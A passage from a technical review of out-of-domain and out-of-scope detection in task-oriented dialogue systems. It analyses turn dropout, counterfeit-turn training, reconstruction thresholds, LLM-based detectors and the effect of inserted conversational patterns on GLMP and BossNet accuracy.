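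The clean-trained HCN scored 0% for the simpler reason that its training data contained no fallback action. Shalyminov's thesis lists 58 distinct system actions in the original training, development and test dialogues, and 59 in the test dialogues with insertions, so the extra action must be the fallback. A network with 58 outputs cannot produce a 59th action, and a network with an unused 59th output learns only to keep its probability low. Either way, the HCN would have scored 0% even if its hidden state perfectly separated foreign requests from valid ones. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the HCN recognises OOD turns, but it does show what happens when a developer trains on dialogues without a fallback.

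The original recordings probably contain a reply close to a fallback. DeepPavlov's *Dialogue Bot for goal-oriented task*, the documentation for an HCN in an open-source toolkit, uses a modified version of the same recordings, and its example templates include "Sorry, I can't hear you." That reply would be about as useful as the official fallback to a user who had asked about frost, but the test would count it as an error, just as it would an unwanted API call.

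An HCN can learn a fallback reply like any other reply if its training dialogues contain one. Williams and colleagues also trained HCNs on customer support dialogues from Microsoft. In one of these, the system asks whether the user has turned on two-step verification, the user asks what that is, and the system apologises and suggests rephrasing the question or talking to a person.

The inserted requests seem to have done very little damage to the rest of the conversation. *Contextual Out-of-Domain Utterance Handling with Counterfeit Data Augmentation* (Lee and Shalyminov, 2019) uses the same insertion procedure and reports that the test dialogues average 22.07 turns before insertion and 27.27 after, so insertions make up about 19% of the turns. If the HCN got all of these wrong and kept its accuracy of 55.7% on everything else, it would score 45.1% overall, only 1.3 points above its actual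 score.

The apologies can account for nearly all of the remaining difference. Each run of about 1.7 foreign requests ends with one apology, so roughly 11% of all turns contain one. The HCN got 45.5% of those turns right, about ten points below its usual accuracy, which lowers its overall accuracy by just over one point. On the remaining turns, it did about as well as it would have without the foreign requests. However, this may overstate how well the HCN handles foreign requests. Williams and colleagues supplied the correct earlier system actions when they scored each turn, and if Shalyminov and Lee did the same, the network never had to continue from its own wrong reply to a foreign request.

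### Turn dropout

Because developers cannot collect every possible OOD request, Shalyminov and Lee make artificial ones from the dialogues they already have, using a method they call turn dropout:

1. Pick a training dialogue at random, and one of its turns.
2. Replace the user's words with a random sequence of words from the model's vocabulary and tokens that stand for an unknown word. Every word in the vocabulary is equally likely, and the sequence is no shorter or longer than real messages.
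3. Leave the context features and all other inputs as they were.
4. Change the correct response to the fallback action.

Williams and colleagues print a Task 6 dialogue in which the user asks for canapés, the system finds no restaurant serving them, and the user suggests European food instead. Turn dropout might change the user's last turn as follows (the random words are invented for illustration).

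| Part of the training example | Original | After turn dropout |
|---|---|---|
| User's words | how about european | frost by detroit |
| Previous system action | Report that no restaurant matches | The same |
| Context features | Values for the current point in the dialogue | The same |
| Correct response | API call | Fallback action |

Training minimises $-\log P(a_t)$ for the correct action $a_t$. For the original example, this raises the probability of an API call after "how about european". For the changed example, it raises the probability of the fallback after three words unrelated to restaurant booking, even though the preceding dialogue is normal. The turn dropout ratio sets the share of turns to replace. Shalyminov and Lee searched between 0.05 and 0.7 and chose 0.4 for the standard HCN, 0.6 for the hierarchical version and 0.3 for the variational one.

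In step 3, the context features may not match the substituted text. These features record which slots have a value, and the code computed them from the user's original words. In the example, they may show that the user has just named a cuisine, although "frost by detroit" names none. A real question about frost would leave the features unchanged from the turn before. Turn dropout also overwrites a valid request, whereas the test inserts a request from another domain and lets the valid one follow. Lee and Shalyminov's later method inserts counterfeit turns, which are real user messages from elsewhere in the same dialogue.

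A more serious reservation is that the vocabulary includes every word in all the datasets, including the foreign requests in the test. Shalyminov and Lee justify this by saying that commercial systems often use word vectors for far more words than their training dialogues contain. That is reasonable, but turn dropout draws its random words from this same vocabulary. Training may therefore include "frost" or "Detroit" many times, always with the fallback as the correct response if the word is absent from the restaurant dialogues. No foreign sentence appears in training, but the network still learns which words are foreign, including those used in the test. With a general vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words, most of the test's foreign words would appear in training rarely or never, and the network would depend much more on similarities between word vectors. The results below could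 therefore be optimistic.

### More foreign requests rejected, fewer noisy requests served

| Model and training | Original test | Test with insertions, all turns | OOD turns | Valid requests with an apology | OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCN, clean | 55.7 | 43.8 | 0 | 45.5 | 0 |
| Hierarchical HCN, clean | 53.1 | 41.8 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |
| Variational HCN, clean | 53.3 | 41.3 | 0 | 41.3 | 0 |
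| HCN, turn dropout | 56.3 | 57.5 | 75.4 | 25.7 | 74.3 |
| Hierarchical HCN, turn dropout | 50.5 | 45.5 | 27.4 | 43.5 | 41.8 |
| Variational HCN, turn dropout | 56.5 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 40.7 | 66.7 |

*Responses chosen correctly, and F1 for the fallback action (%)*

With turn dropout, the standard HCN gave the fallback on three-quarters of the foreign requests, even though its training data contained no real ones. Its accuracy on the original test did not fall. It scored slightly higher on the test with insertions (57.5%) than on the original test (56.3%) because the foreign requests all have the same correct answer. This makes them easier than ordinary Task 6 turns, so adding them raises the average.

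However, accuracy on valid requests that contain an apology fell from 45.5% to 25.7%. A user who says sorry and then asks for a moderately priced restaurant is now much less likely to get the right response.

Recall and F1 are enough to estimate how often the HCN gave the fallback by mistake. The fallback is the correct response to every OOD turn, so accuracy on those turns equals recall. Precision is then $P = F_1R/(2R-F_1)$, or about 73% for the standard HCN. In 100 turns of the augmented test, about 19 of them OOD, this amounts to 14 correct fallbacks and five mistaken ones. Only about 11 of the 100 turns contain an apology. If all five mistakes fell on those turns, the system would be giving the fallback to nearly half of the users who had just apologised. The steady accuracy on the original test suggests that many of the mistakes did fall there.

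Turn dropout does not prepare the network for valid requests that contain strange words. It trains the network to respond to strange words with the fallback, and never includes a valid request with strange words added. Suppose a user says "I'm so sorry, how about european". The three words of the apology count as much in the averaged vector as the three words of the request. If any of them are rare in the restaurant dialogues, they will have appeared in training mostly in artificial turns whose correct response was the fallback. An obvious remedy would be to add random words to some valid requests during training and keep their original responses.

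The position of the apologies may also matter. They always come straight after a foreign request and a fallback, and the network receives the previous action as an input, so this unusual context may cause some of the errors by itself. Adding apologies at other points in the dialogue would show how much the words themselves contribute.

The results are less uniform than the general trade-off Shalyminov and Lee describe, in which every model trained to detect OOD turns becomes less accurate on noisy valid requests. The variational HCN lost only 0.6 points on requests with an apology while learning to reject 53% of requests from other domains, and the hierarchical HCN gained 1.1 points. Only the hierarchical HCN shows the loss of accuracy on clean dialogues that they also describe. The variational figures are averages over three runs and the others apparently come from single runs, so differences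 of about a point may be due to chance, but the standard HCN's fall of nearly 20 points is far too large for that.

The best model depends on what users say. The standard HCN has the highest overall accuracy, gaining about 14 correct responses per 100 turns on foreign requests and losing about two on noisy ones. But nearly a fifth of all turns in that calculation are foreign, and the gain would be smaller in a service where such turns are rare. The variational HCN looks like the safer choice for a developer who wants to avoid turning customers away. Its precision is about 90%, so it gives the fallback wrongly only about once in 100 turns.

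LLM agents need the same balance, although they have more ways to decline. The recovery plan in *ReIn* (2026) passes unsupported requests to a human agent, but only when the system cannot meet the user's needs. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, counts refusing too readily as a failure. In *HoosierHelp* (2026), which tests agents that help people find social services, some simulated users ramble or ask for things the search tool cannot provide. The agent has to pick out the usable details, which is harder than acting on or rejecting a whole message.

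### Why the simplest encoder rejected the most

The standard HCN ignores word order, yet it detected requests from other domains far better than the hierarchical version, which can use word order. Shalyminov and Lee suggest that averaging makes a model depend less on exact word sequences in its training data and more on keywords.

The way turn dropout makes its artificial turns suggests a more specific explanation. These turns are random words, which differ from restaurant requests in both vocabulary and order. A real question about frost differs only in vocabulary, since it is grammatical. A network that reads word by word can learn to give the fallback whenever the words are jumbled, which works on every artificial turn but fails on fluent English. The standard HCN cannot detect jumbled order, so it has to rely on which words occur, and that also works on real requests from other domains.

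The precision and recall of the three models fit this account. The hierarchical HCN has a precision of about 88% but a recall of only 27%. It seldom gave the fallback to a valid request but missed most foreign ones, as one would expect if it had learned to detect incoherent text. It had the highest turn dropout ratio, so a shortage of artificial examples is an unlikely cause. The variational HCN falls between the other two models, with a recall of 53%. It also reads word by word, but it has to predict which words the message contained, so its summary of the message must preserve some of the keywords.

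The explanation also accounts for the standard HCN's trouble with apologies. A model that ignores word order cannot tell that "so sorry man" is a separate phrase in front of an ordinary request. The hierarchical HCN could in principle learn this from the order, and a fluent apology does not look like a jumble of words.

No one seems to have tested this directly, though it would be easy. Shuffling the words of the foreign test requests should sharply improve detection by the hierarchical HCN and leave the standard HCN's score unchanged. Another approach is to make the artificial requests more realistic. *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* used a trained generator to produce them, and its method detected OOD requests significantly better than the methods it was compared with. In some cases the generated requests also improved the classification of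 valid requests.

### Two further sets of dialogues

The thesis extends the insertion test to two sets of Google dialogues, in which users reserve restaurant tables or buy cinema tickets. Lee and Shalyminov had published these results the year before. The restaurant set has 247 distinct actions and the cinema set has 194. Again, the fallback occurs only in the test dialogues with insertions. The improved models learned from counterfeit turns, so there are no results for random-word turn dropout on the Google data. But the results for the HCN trained on clean data can show whether the pattern on Task 6 holds elsewhere.

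| Test dialogues | Training dialogues | Original test (%) | Test with insertions (%) | Expected if only the inserted turns failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 6 | 1,618 | 53.4 | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| Google, restaurant tables | 1,116 | 58.9 | 41.7 | 44.9 |
| Google, cinema tickets | 362 | 41.2 | 27.1 | 32.0 |

For the Google dialogues, a response counts as correct if it is among the network's three most probable actions, because several actions are often appropriate. For Task 6, only the most probable action counts. The last column is calculated from the published dialogue lengths, as above for the earlier HCN. The F1 score for the fallback was necessarily 0 on all three sets.

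Most of the loss again comes from the inserted turns. On the Google dialogues, however, the network also did noticeably worse on the valid turns, which lowered its score by about three more points on restaurant tables and five on cinema tickets, compared with one on Task 6. The extra loss is largest where there were fewest training dialogues. Three datasets with different tasks and scoring rules cannot establish a trend, but an apology or an unexpected question may well disrupt a network more easily when it was trained on only 362 conversations.

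## Recognising an out-of-place turn from its context

A question about frost is strange at any point in a restaurant booking, but "Thank you, goodbye" is strange only at the wrong moment, such as in answer to "What part of town?" Turn dropout teaches a network to notice strange words. Lee and Shalyminov instead proposed training on ordinary messages placed at the wrong moment, so that the network would learn to judge a message by the conversation around it. They point out that most earlier OOD detectors judge each message alone and need either real OOD examples or a manually set threshold.

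### Inserted turns and damaged turns

Foreign requests lowered the clean-trained HCN's accuracy on all three test sets, mainly because the model got every inserted turn wrong. The dialogue lengths also allow a rough estimate of its accuracy on the original turns.

On Task 6, its overall accuracy was 41.95% after the average dialogue had grown from 22.07 turns to 27.27. If all its correct responses fell on the original turns, its accuracy there was

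$$41.95 \times \frac{27.27}{22.07} \approx 51.8\%$$

This is only 1.6 points below its accuracy on the undisturbed dialogues.

| Test dialogues | Accuracy before insertion (%) | Estimated accuracy on the same turns after insertion (%) | Overall fall due to inserted turns (points) | Overall fall due to damaged turns (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 6 | 53.4 | 51.8 | 10.2 | 1.3 |
| Google, restaurant tables | 58.9 | 54.6 | 14.0 | 3.3 |
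| Google, cinema tickets | 41.2 | 34.9 | 9.2 | 4.9 |

The estimate assumes that the published lengths count turns the same way before and after insertion, and that no inserted turn was scored as correct. The second assumption is slightly less safe for the Google dialogues, where a turn is scored as correct if the right action is among the network's three most probable. But a network is unlikely to rank an action that high if it never occurred in training.

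Some of the drop in accuracy must come from the apologies that the program adds to valid requests. According to the insertion procedure's figures, between 14% and 19% of the original turns contain one. If these turns accounted for the whole drop, the network's accuracy on them would have fallen by about 11 points on Task 6 and by 36 points, to 5%, on the cinema dialogues. That seems too low, so the foreign requests probably also made the network worse at handling ordinary cinema turns.

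### Reconstruction scores

To detect foreign requests, Lee and Shalyminov added an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Theirs squeezes each user message into 200 numbers and writes it out again word by word. It trains only on messages from the system's own domain, so it should rebuild "something cheap in the north" well and a question about buses badly. For a message with words $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the reconstruction score is

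$$r_t = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_{\text{dec}}(x_i)$$

where $P_{\text{dec}}(x_i)$ is the probability that the autoencoder gives to the correct word at that position. The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the published scores are positive and rise with strangeness. The highest score of any Task 6 training message was 6.16. With natural logarithms, this means that the autoencoder gave the correct words a typical probability of about 1 in 470.

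Lee and Shalyminov tested the obvious rule, which gives the fallback whenever the score exceeds a fixed threshold. With the threshold set to the highest score in training, accuracy on the original Task 6 test fell from 53.4% to 31.3%. Every fallback on that test is a mistake, so if the rule overrode correct and incorrect responses equally often, it rejected about four in ten valid messages. This is probably because the autoencoder rebuilt the messages it was trained on better than new ones, even ordinary ones.

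A higher threshold works better, but developers need real OOD data to find it. Lee and Shalyminov tried whole numbers from 6 to 10 on the test with insertions. Thresholds of 6, 7 and 8 gave accuracies between 40% and 44%, 9 gave 52.2%, and 10 gave 47.3%.

### Counterfeit turns

Their alternative, which they call AE-HCN, passes the score to the HCN as one more input and lets training decide what to do with it:

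$$h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(h_{t-1},\,[u_t;\,a_{t-1};\,s_t;\,r_t])$$

The network still needs examples in which the fallback is correct. Lee and Shalyminov make these as follows:

1. Go through a training dialogue and select turns at random, each with a probability of 15%. Insert a counterfeit turn before every selected turn.
2. For the user's words, copy a random user message from the same dialogue.
3. Copy the previous system action and the context features from the selected turn.
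4. Draw a reconstruction score at random, with all values between the training maximum and 30 equally likely.
5. Set the correct response to the fallback action.

In the dialogue where the system finds no restaurant serving canapés, the result might look like this (the copied message and both scores are invented).

| Part of the training example | Counterfeit turn | Original turn, which follows it |
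|---|---|---|
| User's words | thank you good bye | how about european |
| Previous system action | Report that no restaurant matches | The same |
| Reconstruction score | 17.3, drawn at random | 2.1, computed from the words |
| Correct response | Fallback action | API call |

The random score is false, because the autoencoder would rebuild "thank you good bye" easily. It stands in for the score of a real foreign request, which nobody knows in advance. Lee and Shalyminov chose a uniform distribution because it assumes the least, and they hoped it would make the network also consider other evidence, such as whether the message fits the system's last question.

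The difficulty with this reasoning is that every counterfeit turn scores above the maximum for real training turns, so the network could reach zero error using the score alone, without the context. If it had learned exactly that rule, it would have failed as the fixed threshold did. It didn't, so it must have learned something less strict. It may have learned to use the context, or it may only respond gradually to the score. Only about 12% of the random scores on Task 6 fall below 9, so a network that responds gradually could end up with a working boundary well above 6.16. Training one network on misplaced messages without the score, and another on the score without misplaced messages, would show which of them matters, but Lee and Shalyminov report neither experiment.

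### Results on three sets of dialogues

They also tested AE-HCN-CNN, which replaces the averaged word vectors with a convolutional network that processes the message in overlapping groups of two and three words.

| Test | HCN | HCN with fixed threshold | AE-HCN | AE-HCN-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 6, original | 53.4 | 31.3 | 53.6 | 55.0 |
| Task 6, with insertions | 42.0 | 41.1 | 55.0 | 55.4 |
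| Task 6, fallback F1 | 0 | 48.7 | 73.4 | 70.4 |
| Restaurant tables, original | 58.9 | 51.9 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Restaurant tables, with insertions | 41.7 | 55.4 | 58.9 | 64.5 |
| Restaurant tables, fallback F1 | 0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 81.3 |
| Cinema tickets, original | 41.2 | 31.1 | 40.6 | 45.1 |
| Cinema tickets, with insertions | 27.1 | 42.8 | 48.6 | 52.8 |
| Cinema tickets, fallback F1 | 0 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 68.6 |

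*Responses chosen correctly, and F1 for the fallback action (%)*

Counterfeit turns raised accuracy on the tests with insertions by 13 to 26 points, even though the training data contained no foreign request, and lowered it by at most two points on the original tests. The fixed threshold did much better on the Google dialogues than on Task 6, so the case against it is weaker than it appears from Task 6 alone.

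The best evidence that context helps is that AE-HCN outperformed the simple rule even when the rule's threshold, 9, was chosen on the test data. AE-HCN reached 55.0% accuracy and an F1 of 73.4%, against 52.2% and 63.9% for the rule. However, the rule's accuracy rises by more than eight points between thresholds of 8 and 9, so a value that Lee and Shalyminov did not try, such as 9.5, might narrow the gap.

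They attribute the good results of AE-HCN-CNN on the original tests to the counterfeit turns, which they think keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. They did not train the network without counterfeit turns, so the convolutional reader could equally be responsible.

On Task 6 the method is no better than turn dropout, which gave the standard HCN an accuracy of 57.5% with insertions and an F1 of 74.3%. The method's advantage is that its counterfeit messages contain no foreign words, whereas turn dropout drew its random words from a vocabulary that included the test vocabulary. Turn dropout also made the standard HCN much worse at handling valid requests with an apology. Lee and Shalyminov give no separate figure for those requests, so it is unclear whether counterfeit turns have the same side effect.

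The share of counterfeit turns has little effect. With AE-HCN-CNN on Task 6, accuracy on the test with insertions stayed between 55.4% and 57.3% for shares from 5% to 30%, and F1 varied between 69.7% and 75.6% with no trend. Lee and Shalyminov contrast this stability with how sensitive the results are to the threshold. But the setting that corresponds to a threshold is the range of the random scores, which they kept fixed.

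### Starting from a few real examples

Newer work usually calls such requests out-of-scope rather than out-of-domain. *GOLD* (Chen and Yu, 2021) uses the term broadly, to include messages that are ambiguous at that point in the conversation. Chen and Yu doubt that a developer can make good out-of-scope examples by altering in-scope ones, and they cite counterfeit turns as an example of this approach. Their method starts with a small set of real out-of-scope dialogues, equal to 1% of the in-scope training data. It finds messages in other datasets that resemble the user's last message in each dialogue, and swaps them in to create new dialogues. It keeps the new dialogues that a majority of three existing detectors classify as out of scope.

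Chen and Yu set each detector to catch 95% of out-of-scope turns, then measured the share of valid turns it wrongly rejected. On STAR, a collection of conversations about many tasks, the best earlier detector rejected 72% of valid turns and GOLD rejected 56%. On ROSTD, where every example is a single command, the figures were 2.6% and 0.2%. One likely reason the rates are so much higher on STAR is that some of its turns are out of scope only because of the preceding conversation, but STAR also has 152 kinds of valid request, compared with 13 in ROSTD.

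One of Chen and Yu's variants comes close to testing counterfeit turns. When they took the replacement messages from the same dataset as the dialogues, detection was worse on all three of their datasets than with questions from the website Quora. Detection was also worse with medical questions than with Quora questions. Chen and Yu conclude that the most useful artificial examples lie near the border between valid and out-of-scope requests. Real examples still mattered most. Performance dropped sharply with half as many of them, even with twice as many artificial dialogues for each.

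Feng and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing Out-Of-Domain Utterance Detection with Data Augmentation Based on Word Embeddings*, had already found a smaller benefit from variety. When they chose outside sentences with a wider range of word meanings, without adding more sentences, their classifier missed 14.4% of out-of-domain messages on a set of programming questions, down from 17.0%.

### Thresholds and language models

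Fixed thresholds are still in use. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people that gave the fallback whenever its classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. They labelled 3,030 different messages that had triggered it. About 71% were not meant for the assistant, such as background conversation or television. Another 24% were valid requests that it should have served, about seven times as many as the 3.4% that asked for something it couldn't do.

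One remedy is to use the threshold only to decide which messages to check further. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a small classifier handles most messages, assigning each one an intent, meaning the kind of request it makes. The system computes a reconstruction error from the classifier's internal representation and uses it to pick out doubtful messages for a language model, Llama 3.1-8B. The language model then chooses one of the three most likely intents or declares the message out of scope. With this design, a badly placed threshold mostly wastes computing time. On messages from a deployed booking system, the overall F1 score stayed between 85.0% and 85.7% whether the system passed few messages or all of them to the language model.

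Zaera and colleagues train the language model on examples that resemble counterfeit turns. Each example pairs an ordinary, valid message with three intents that do not match it, and the correct answer is "out of scope". The words are normal but do not fit their setting, which here is a list of intents rather than a conversation. When the language model judged every booking message, this training raised the share of out-of-scope messages it caught from 40% to 70%. Both before and after the training, only about half of the messages it flagged were out of scope.

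Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, address the choice of threshold itself. They read the internal state of a language model at one layer, turn it into a score with a simple linear formula, and set the threshold on valid messages that played no part in fitting the score. This avoids the mistake of using the training maximum. If the threshold is the value that a share $\varepsilon$ of $M$ such messages exceed, the chance of rejecting a new valid message is at most

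$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}$$

With 200 messages and a target of 5%, the limit is about 5.5%. The guarantee holds only if new messages come from the same source as those 200, so it would not cover users who suddenly start to apologise or ramble. The method also needs some out-of-scope examples to fit the score, and counterfeit turns were meant to make such examples unnecessary. The method separated travel requests from banking requests perfectly. When Li and colleagues divided 77 banking intents into supported and unsupported ones, a threshold that caught 95% of unsupported requests rejected 18% of valid ones, compared with 83% for the best standard detector.

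A large language model can also detect out-of-scope messages without training examples. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of 150 intents and compared it with RoBERTa, a smaller language model that they trained on 15,250 labelled messages. Claude caught 86% of out-of-scope messages and RoBERTa 58%, but Claude was less accurate on valid messages (89% against 96%). These figures imply that Claude makes fewer errors overall only when more than about a fifth of all messages are out of scope. Claude was also slower, taking a median of 981 milliseconds per message against 2.4 for RoBERTa. Cost and speed are reasons to keep developing small detectors, such as the one in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026), which decides whether a message is in scope before a separate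 step assigns the intent.

A strong model with written instructions can recognise nearly all requests as far from its task as the frost question. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) told language models to act as assistants with one purpose, such as scheduling medical appointments, then asked them general knowledge questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99.9% of these, GPT-5 98.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 95.1%. Llama-3.3 70B declined only 70% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 8%, so developers can't assume that every language model will keep to its task.

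### What language models make of the context

Most of these tests present one message at a time, so they cannot measure the skill that Lee and Shalyminov wanted to teach. In the closest current test, *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues at Netflix (2026) joined the openings of unrelated conversations and asked ten language models whether each user turn continued the topic or changed it. OpenAI's o3 had an F1 score of 97% for topic changes in question-and-answer dialogues, but only 76% in casual chat, probably because small talk often changes topic anyway. Llama 3.1-8B scored 62% and 55%. Most models did worse the later the change came. All ten date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

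The models also had to list the earlier turns that were still relevant, and at a change of topic the correct list is empty. GPT-4o-mini detected topic changes in casual chat quite well, with an F1 of 81%, but it listed earlier turns at every one of them. A booking agent with this fault could recognise a new request and still fill it in with the old city or date.

Detection can be poor even when a model has the preceding turns. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) gave three language models the preceding lines of dialogues from television series. The models' F1 scores for out-of-scope lines ranged from 12% to 39%. People scored only 63% on the same data, so the labels are hard to agree on. A small trained classifier reached 49% by rejecting nearly every line, and it got only 11% of the valid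 lines right.

In a working service, the hardest requests are often close to valid ones. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, simulated users who asked for things just outside an agent's abilities, such as a window seat from a train booking tool that has no seat option. All five language models they tested completed fewer tasks as a result, even though the agent only had to decline the extra request and carry on. *AgentAbstain* includes tasks in which the necessary tool is missing, each paired with a version in which it is available. The 17 models handled both versions correctly in 67% of these pairs on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 97%. The average was much lower, at 28%, when the reason to stop was a contradiction between two pieces of evidence.

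## Ordinary conversational turns that benchmarks leave out

In the experiments so far, users either stumbled over a restaurant request or asked for something the system could not provide. A fluent user with a valid request can also surprise a system, for example by first asking what it can do, or by saying "oh well" when an answer doesn't help. Ganhotra and colleagues added turns like these to two sets of test conversations and measured how much the accuracy of two neural systems fell. They argue that datasets lack such turns because people confuse them with chit-chat, although speakers use them to manage the conversation.

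### From 100 patterns to nine

The turns come from the Natural Conversation Framework, a catalogue of 100 conversation patterns from IBM. It adapts findings from conversation analysis, the study of naturally occurring talk, for people who design chatbots. Each pattern is a short script of actions. In one, the user checks whether the system can help, the system tells them to go ahead, and the user then makes the full request.

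Ganhotra and colleagues kept the 32 patterns they judged most common in goal-oriented conversation. The other 68 belong to settings such as quizzes and question-and-answer jokes. For each pattern they kept, they wrote rules to find places in the test conversations where a real user might have used it. The rules relied on labels already in the datasets, such as the slot values in a user's message. They inserted new user turns and system replies at these places, then read a random 20% of the changed conversations to check that they still made sense. They settled on nine patterns, presumably because the other 23 were hard to insert coherently.

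| Pattern | What happens | In-car conversations changed (of 304) | Restaurant conversations changed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening question | The user asks whether the system can help before making the request | 64 | 54 |
| Request for choices | "What are my choices?" | – | 143 |
| Request for an example | "Can you give an example?" | 23 | – |
| Misunderstanding report | The user tells the system that it misunderstood | 35 | 314 |
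| Correction by the system | "Oh, you mean a different place." | 24 | 522 |
| Closer after an unhelpful answer | "Too bad" or "oh well" | 6 | 811 |
| Closer after a clarification | "OK" or "thank you" once the system has explained or repeated something | 139 | 189 |
| Capability question | "Tell me more about restaurant recommendations." | 151 | 811 |
| Recipient correction | "I'm not talking to you." | 100 | – |

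The restaurant conversations are the full bookings from bAbI Task 5. The in-car conversations come from the Stanford Multi-Domain Dataset, in which one crowd worker played a driver and another played the car's assistant. The in-car conversations average fewer than three turns per side and deal with appointments, the weather and navigation. Every restaurant conversation received at least one pattern, and 98% received two or more. Of the in-car conversations, 95% received at least one.

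### BossNet and GLMP

Both systems generate their responses and can copy names from the dialogue history or from a database. *Disentangling Language and Knowledge in Task-Oriented Dialogs* introduced BossNet, which encodes each utterance and each database entry as a separate sequence. BossNet chooses a word to copy by weighting the utterances first and then the words within them. An extra penalty in training pushes it to copy database words rather than learn to produce them itself, so that it can handle changes to the database.

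Wu, Socher and Xiong (2019) introduced GLMP in *Global-to-local Memory Pointer Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue*. Its encoder reads the whole conversation as one sequence and stores a representation of each word in a memory, alongside the database entries. The model then uses the encoder's final state to score each item in the memory between 0 and 1, and these scores filter what it may copy. The decoder first writes a sketch of the response, such as "@poi is @distance away", where "poi" means point of interest. It then replaces each placeholder with an item from the filtered memory to produce, for example, "Starbucks is 1 mile away".

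Ganhotra and colleagues trained both systems on the original conversations, using the best settings that the systems' designers had reported.

### Results on the altered conversations

| Test | Measure | BossNet, original | BossNet, altered | GLMP, original | GLMP, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-car | Entity F1 | 36.3 | 21.8 | 55.4 | 21.1 |
| In-car | BLEU | 5.4 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 4.7 |
| Restaurant | Per-response accuracy | 97.8 | 90.4 | 99.2 | 87.2 |
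| Restaurant | Per-dialogue accuracy | 67.2 | 37.9 | 88.5 | 12.7 |
| Restaurant, new names | Per-response accuracy | 90.8 | 83.7 | 92.3 | 84.0 |
| Restaurant, new names | Per-dialogue accuracy | 12.1 | 7.0 | 21.8 | 5.9 |

Ganhotra and colleagues report that GLMP's entity F1 fell by 62% (34 points) and its per-dialogue accuracy by more than 85% (76 points), with percentages relative to their starting scores. On the same restaurant conversations, its per-response accuracy fell by only 12%, so the choice of measure affects how large the decline looks more than the choice between points and percentages does.

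This also undermines their conclusion that performance dropped much less on the restaurant data than on the in-car data, which they attribute to the restaurant data's small, fixed set of responses. Per-response accuracy on the restaurant data did drop much less, but GLMP's per-dialogue accuracy there fell by more than its F1 on the in-car data, in both relative terms and points. Per-response accuracy and entity F1 measure different things, so the results can't show which dataset had the larger drop in performance.

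GLMP scored better on every original test. On the altered tests, BossNet was ahead or about level on everything except BLEU, so a developer who chose by scores on clean data would have picked the system whose scores fell more. One possible reason is that an inserted exchange changes how GLMP encodes everything after it, whereas BossNet encodes each utterance separately. This is a guess, because the comparison covers only two systems and they differ in many other ways.

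### The cost of each pattern

Ganhotra and colleagues also tested GLMP on the in-car conversations with one pattern at a time. Capability questions lowered entity F1 from 55.4 to 27.6, and no other pattern lowered it below 50.

These scores average over all 304 conversations, including those that a pattern did not change. The last two columns below adjust for this, using the published conversation lengths and dividing each fall in score by the share of conversations changed. F1 scores do not average exactly, so the last column is only a rough guide.

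| Pattern added | Entity F1, all conversations | Conversations changed | Utterances added to each | Estimated fall in F1 in changed conversations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capability question | 27.6 | 151 | 10 | 56 |
| Request for an example | 53.5 | 23 | 2 | 25 |
| Screening question | 51.6 | 64 | 2 | 18 |
| Recipient correction | 50.2 | 100 | 8 | 16 |
| Closer after an unhelpful answer | 55.2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
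| Misunderstanding report | 55.0 | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| Correction by the system | 55.2 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Closer after a clarification | 55.2 | 139 | 2 | 0 |

Capability questions changed half of the conversations and halved the score, as would happen if GLMP no longer got any names, times or addresses right in those conversations. The screening question has little effect on the published averages but seems to lower scores considerably in the conversations where it occurs. The request for an example seems to do similar damage, although 23 conversations are too few to be sure. A thank-you after a clarification seems harmless, since it changed 139 conversations and F1 barely moved. Some of these thank-yous may have come after the last scored response, where they could not affect the scores. However, BLEU rose slightly, from 14.2 to 14.7, so at least some of them probably came earlier.

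The patterns do not seem to make each other worse. The eight separate drops add up to 39 points, but GLMP lost only 34 when all the patterns were present at once.

### Longer history or new names?

Ganhotra and colleagues give two reasons why capability questions hurt performance. The questions and answers make the conversation much longer, because the assistant has three kinds of service to describe. The answers also contain names that did not occur in the original conversation.

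Length alone does not explain the drops in performance well. Recipient corrections add eight utterances, nearly as many as the ten that capability questions add, but lower performance far less. Screening questions add only two utterances and lower performance about as much as recipient corrections.

GLMP's design suits new names better than ordinary conversational turns. It copies words from a memory that includes the whole conversation, so when the assistant describes its services, every word of the description becomes a candidate for every gap in later responses. If the assistant has just mentioned several places and the driver asks for the nearest petrol station, the filter has to exclude all of those places.

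A third possible cause is the position of the added turns. GLMP stores each word with the number of its turn. Five question-and-answer pairs at the start of a conversation would move the driver's first request from turn one to turn six, and few of the short training conversations can have had a sixth turn. Recipient corrections could come later and shift less of the conversation. To separate the three possible causes, one could insert ten utterances without names, or put all the names into a single reply, and try both at different points in the conversation.

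### From single responses to whole conversations

A small loss of accuracy per response can become a large loss per conversation. If a system gets each response right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that it gets all $n$ responses in a conversation right is

$$p^n$$

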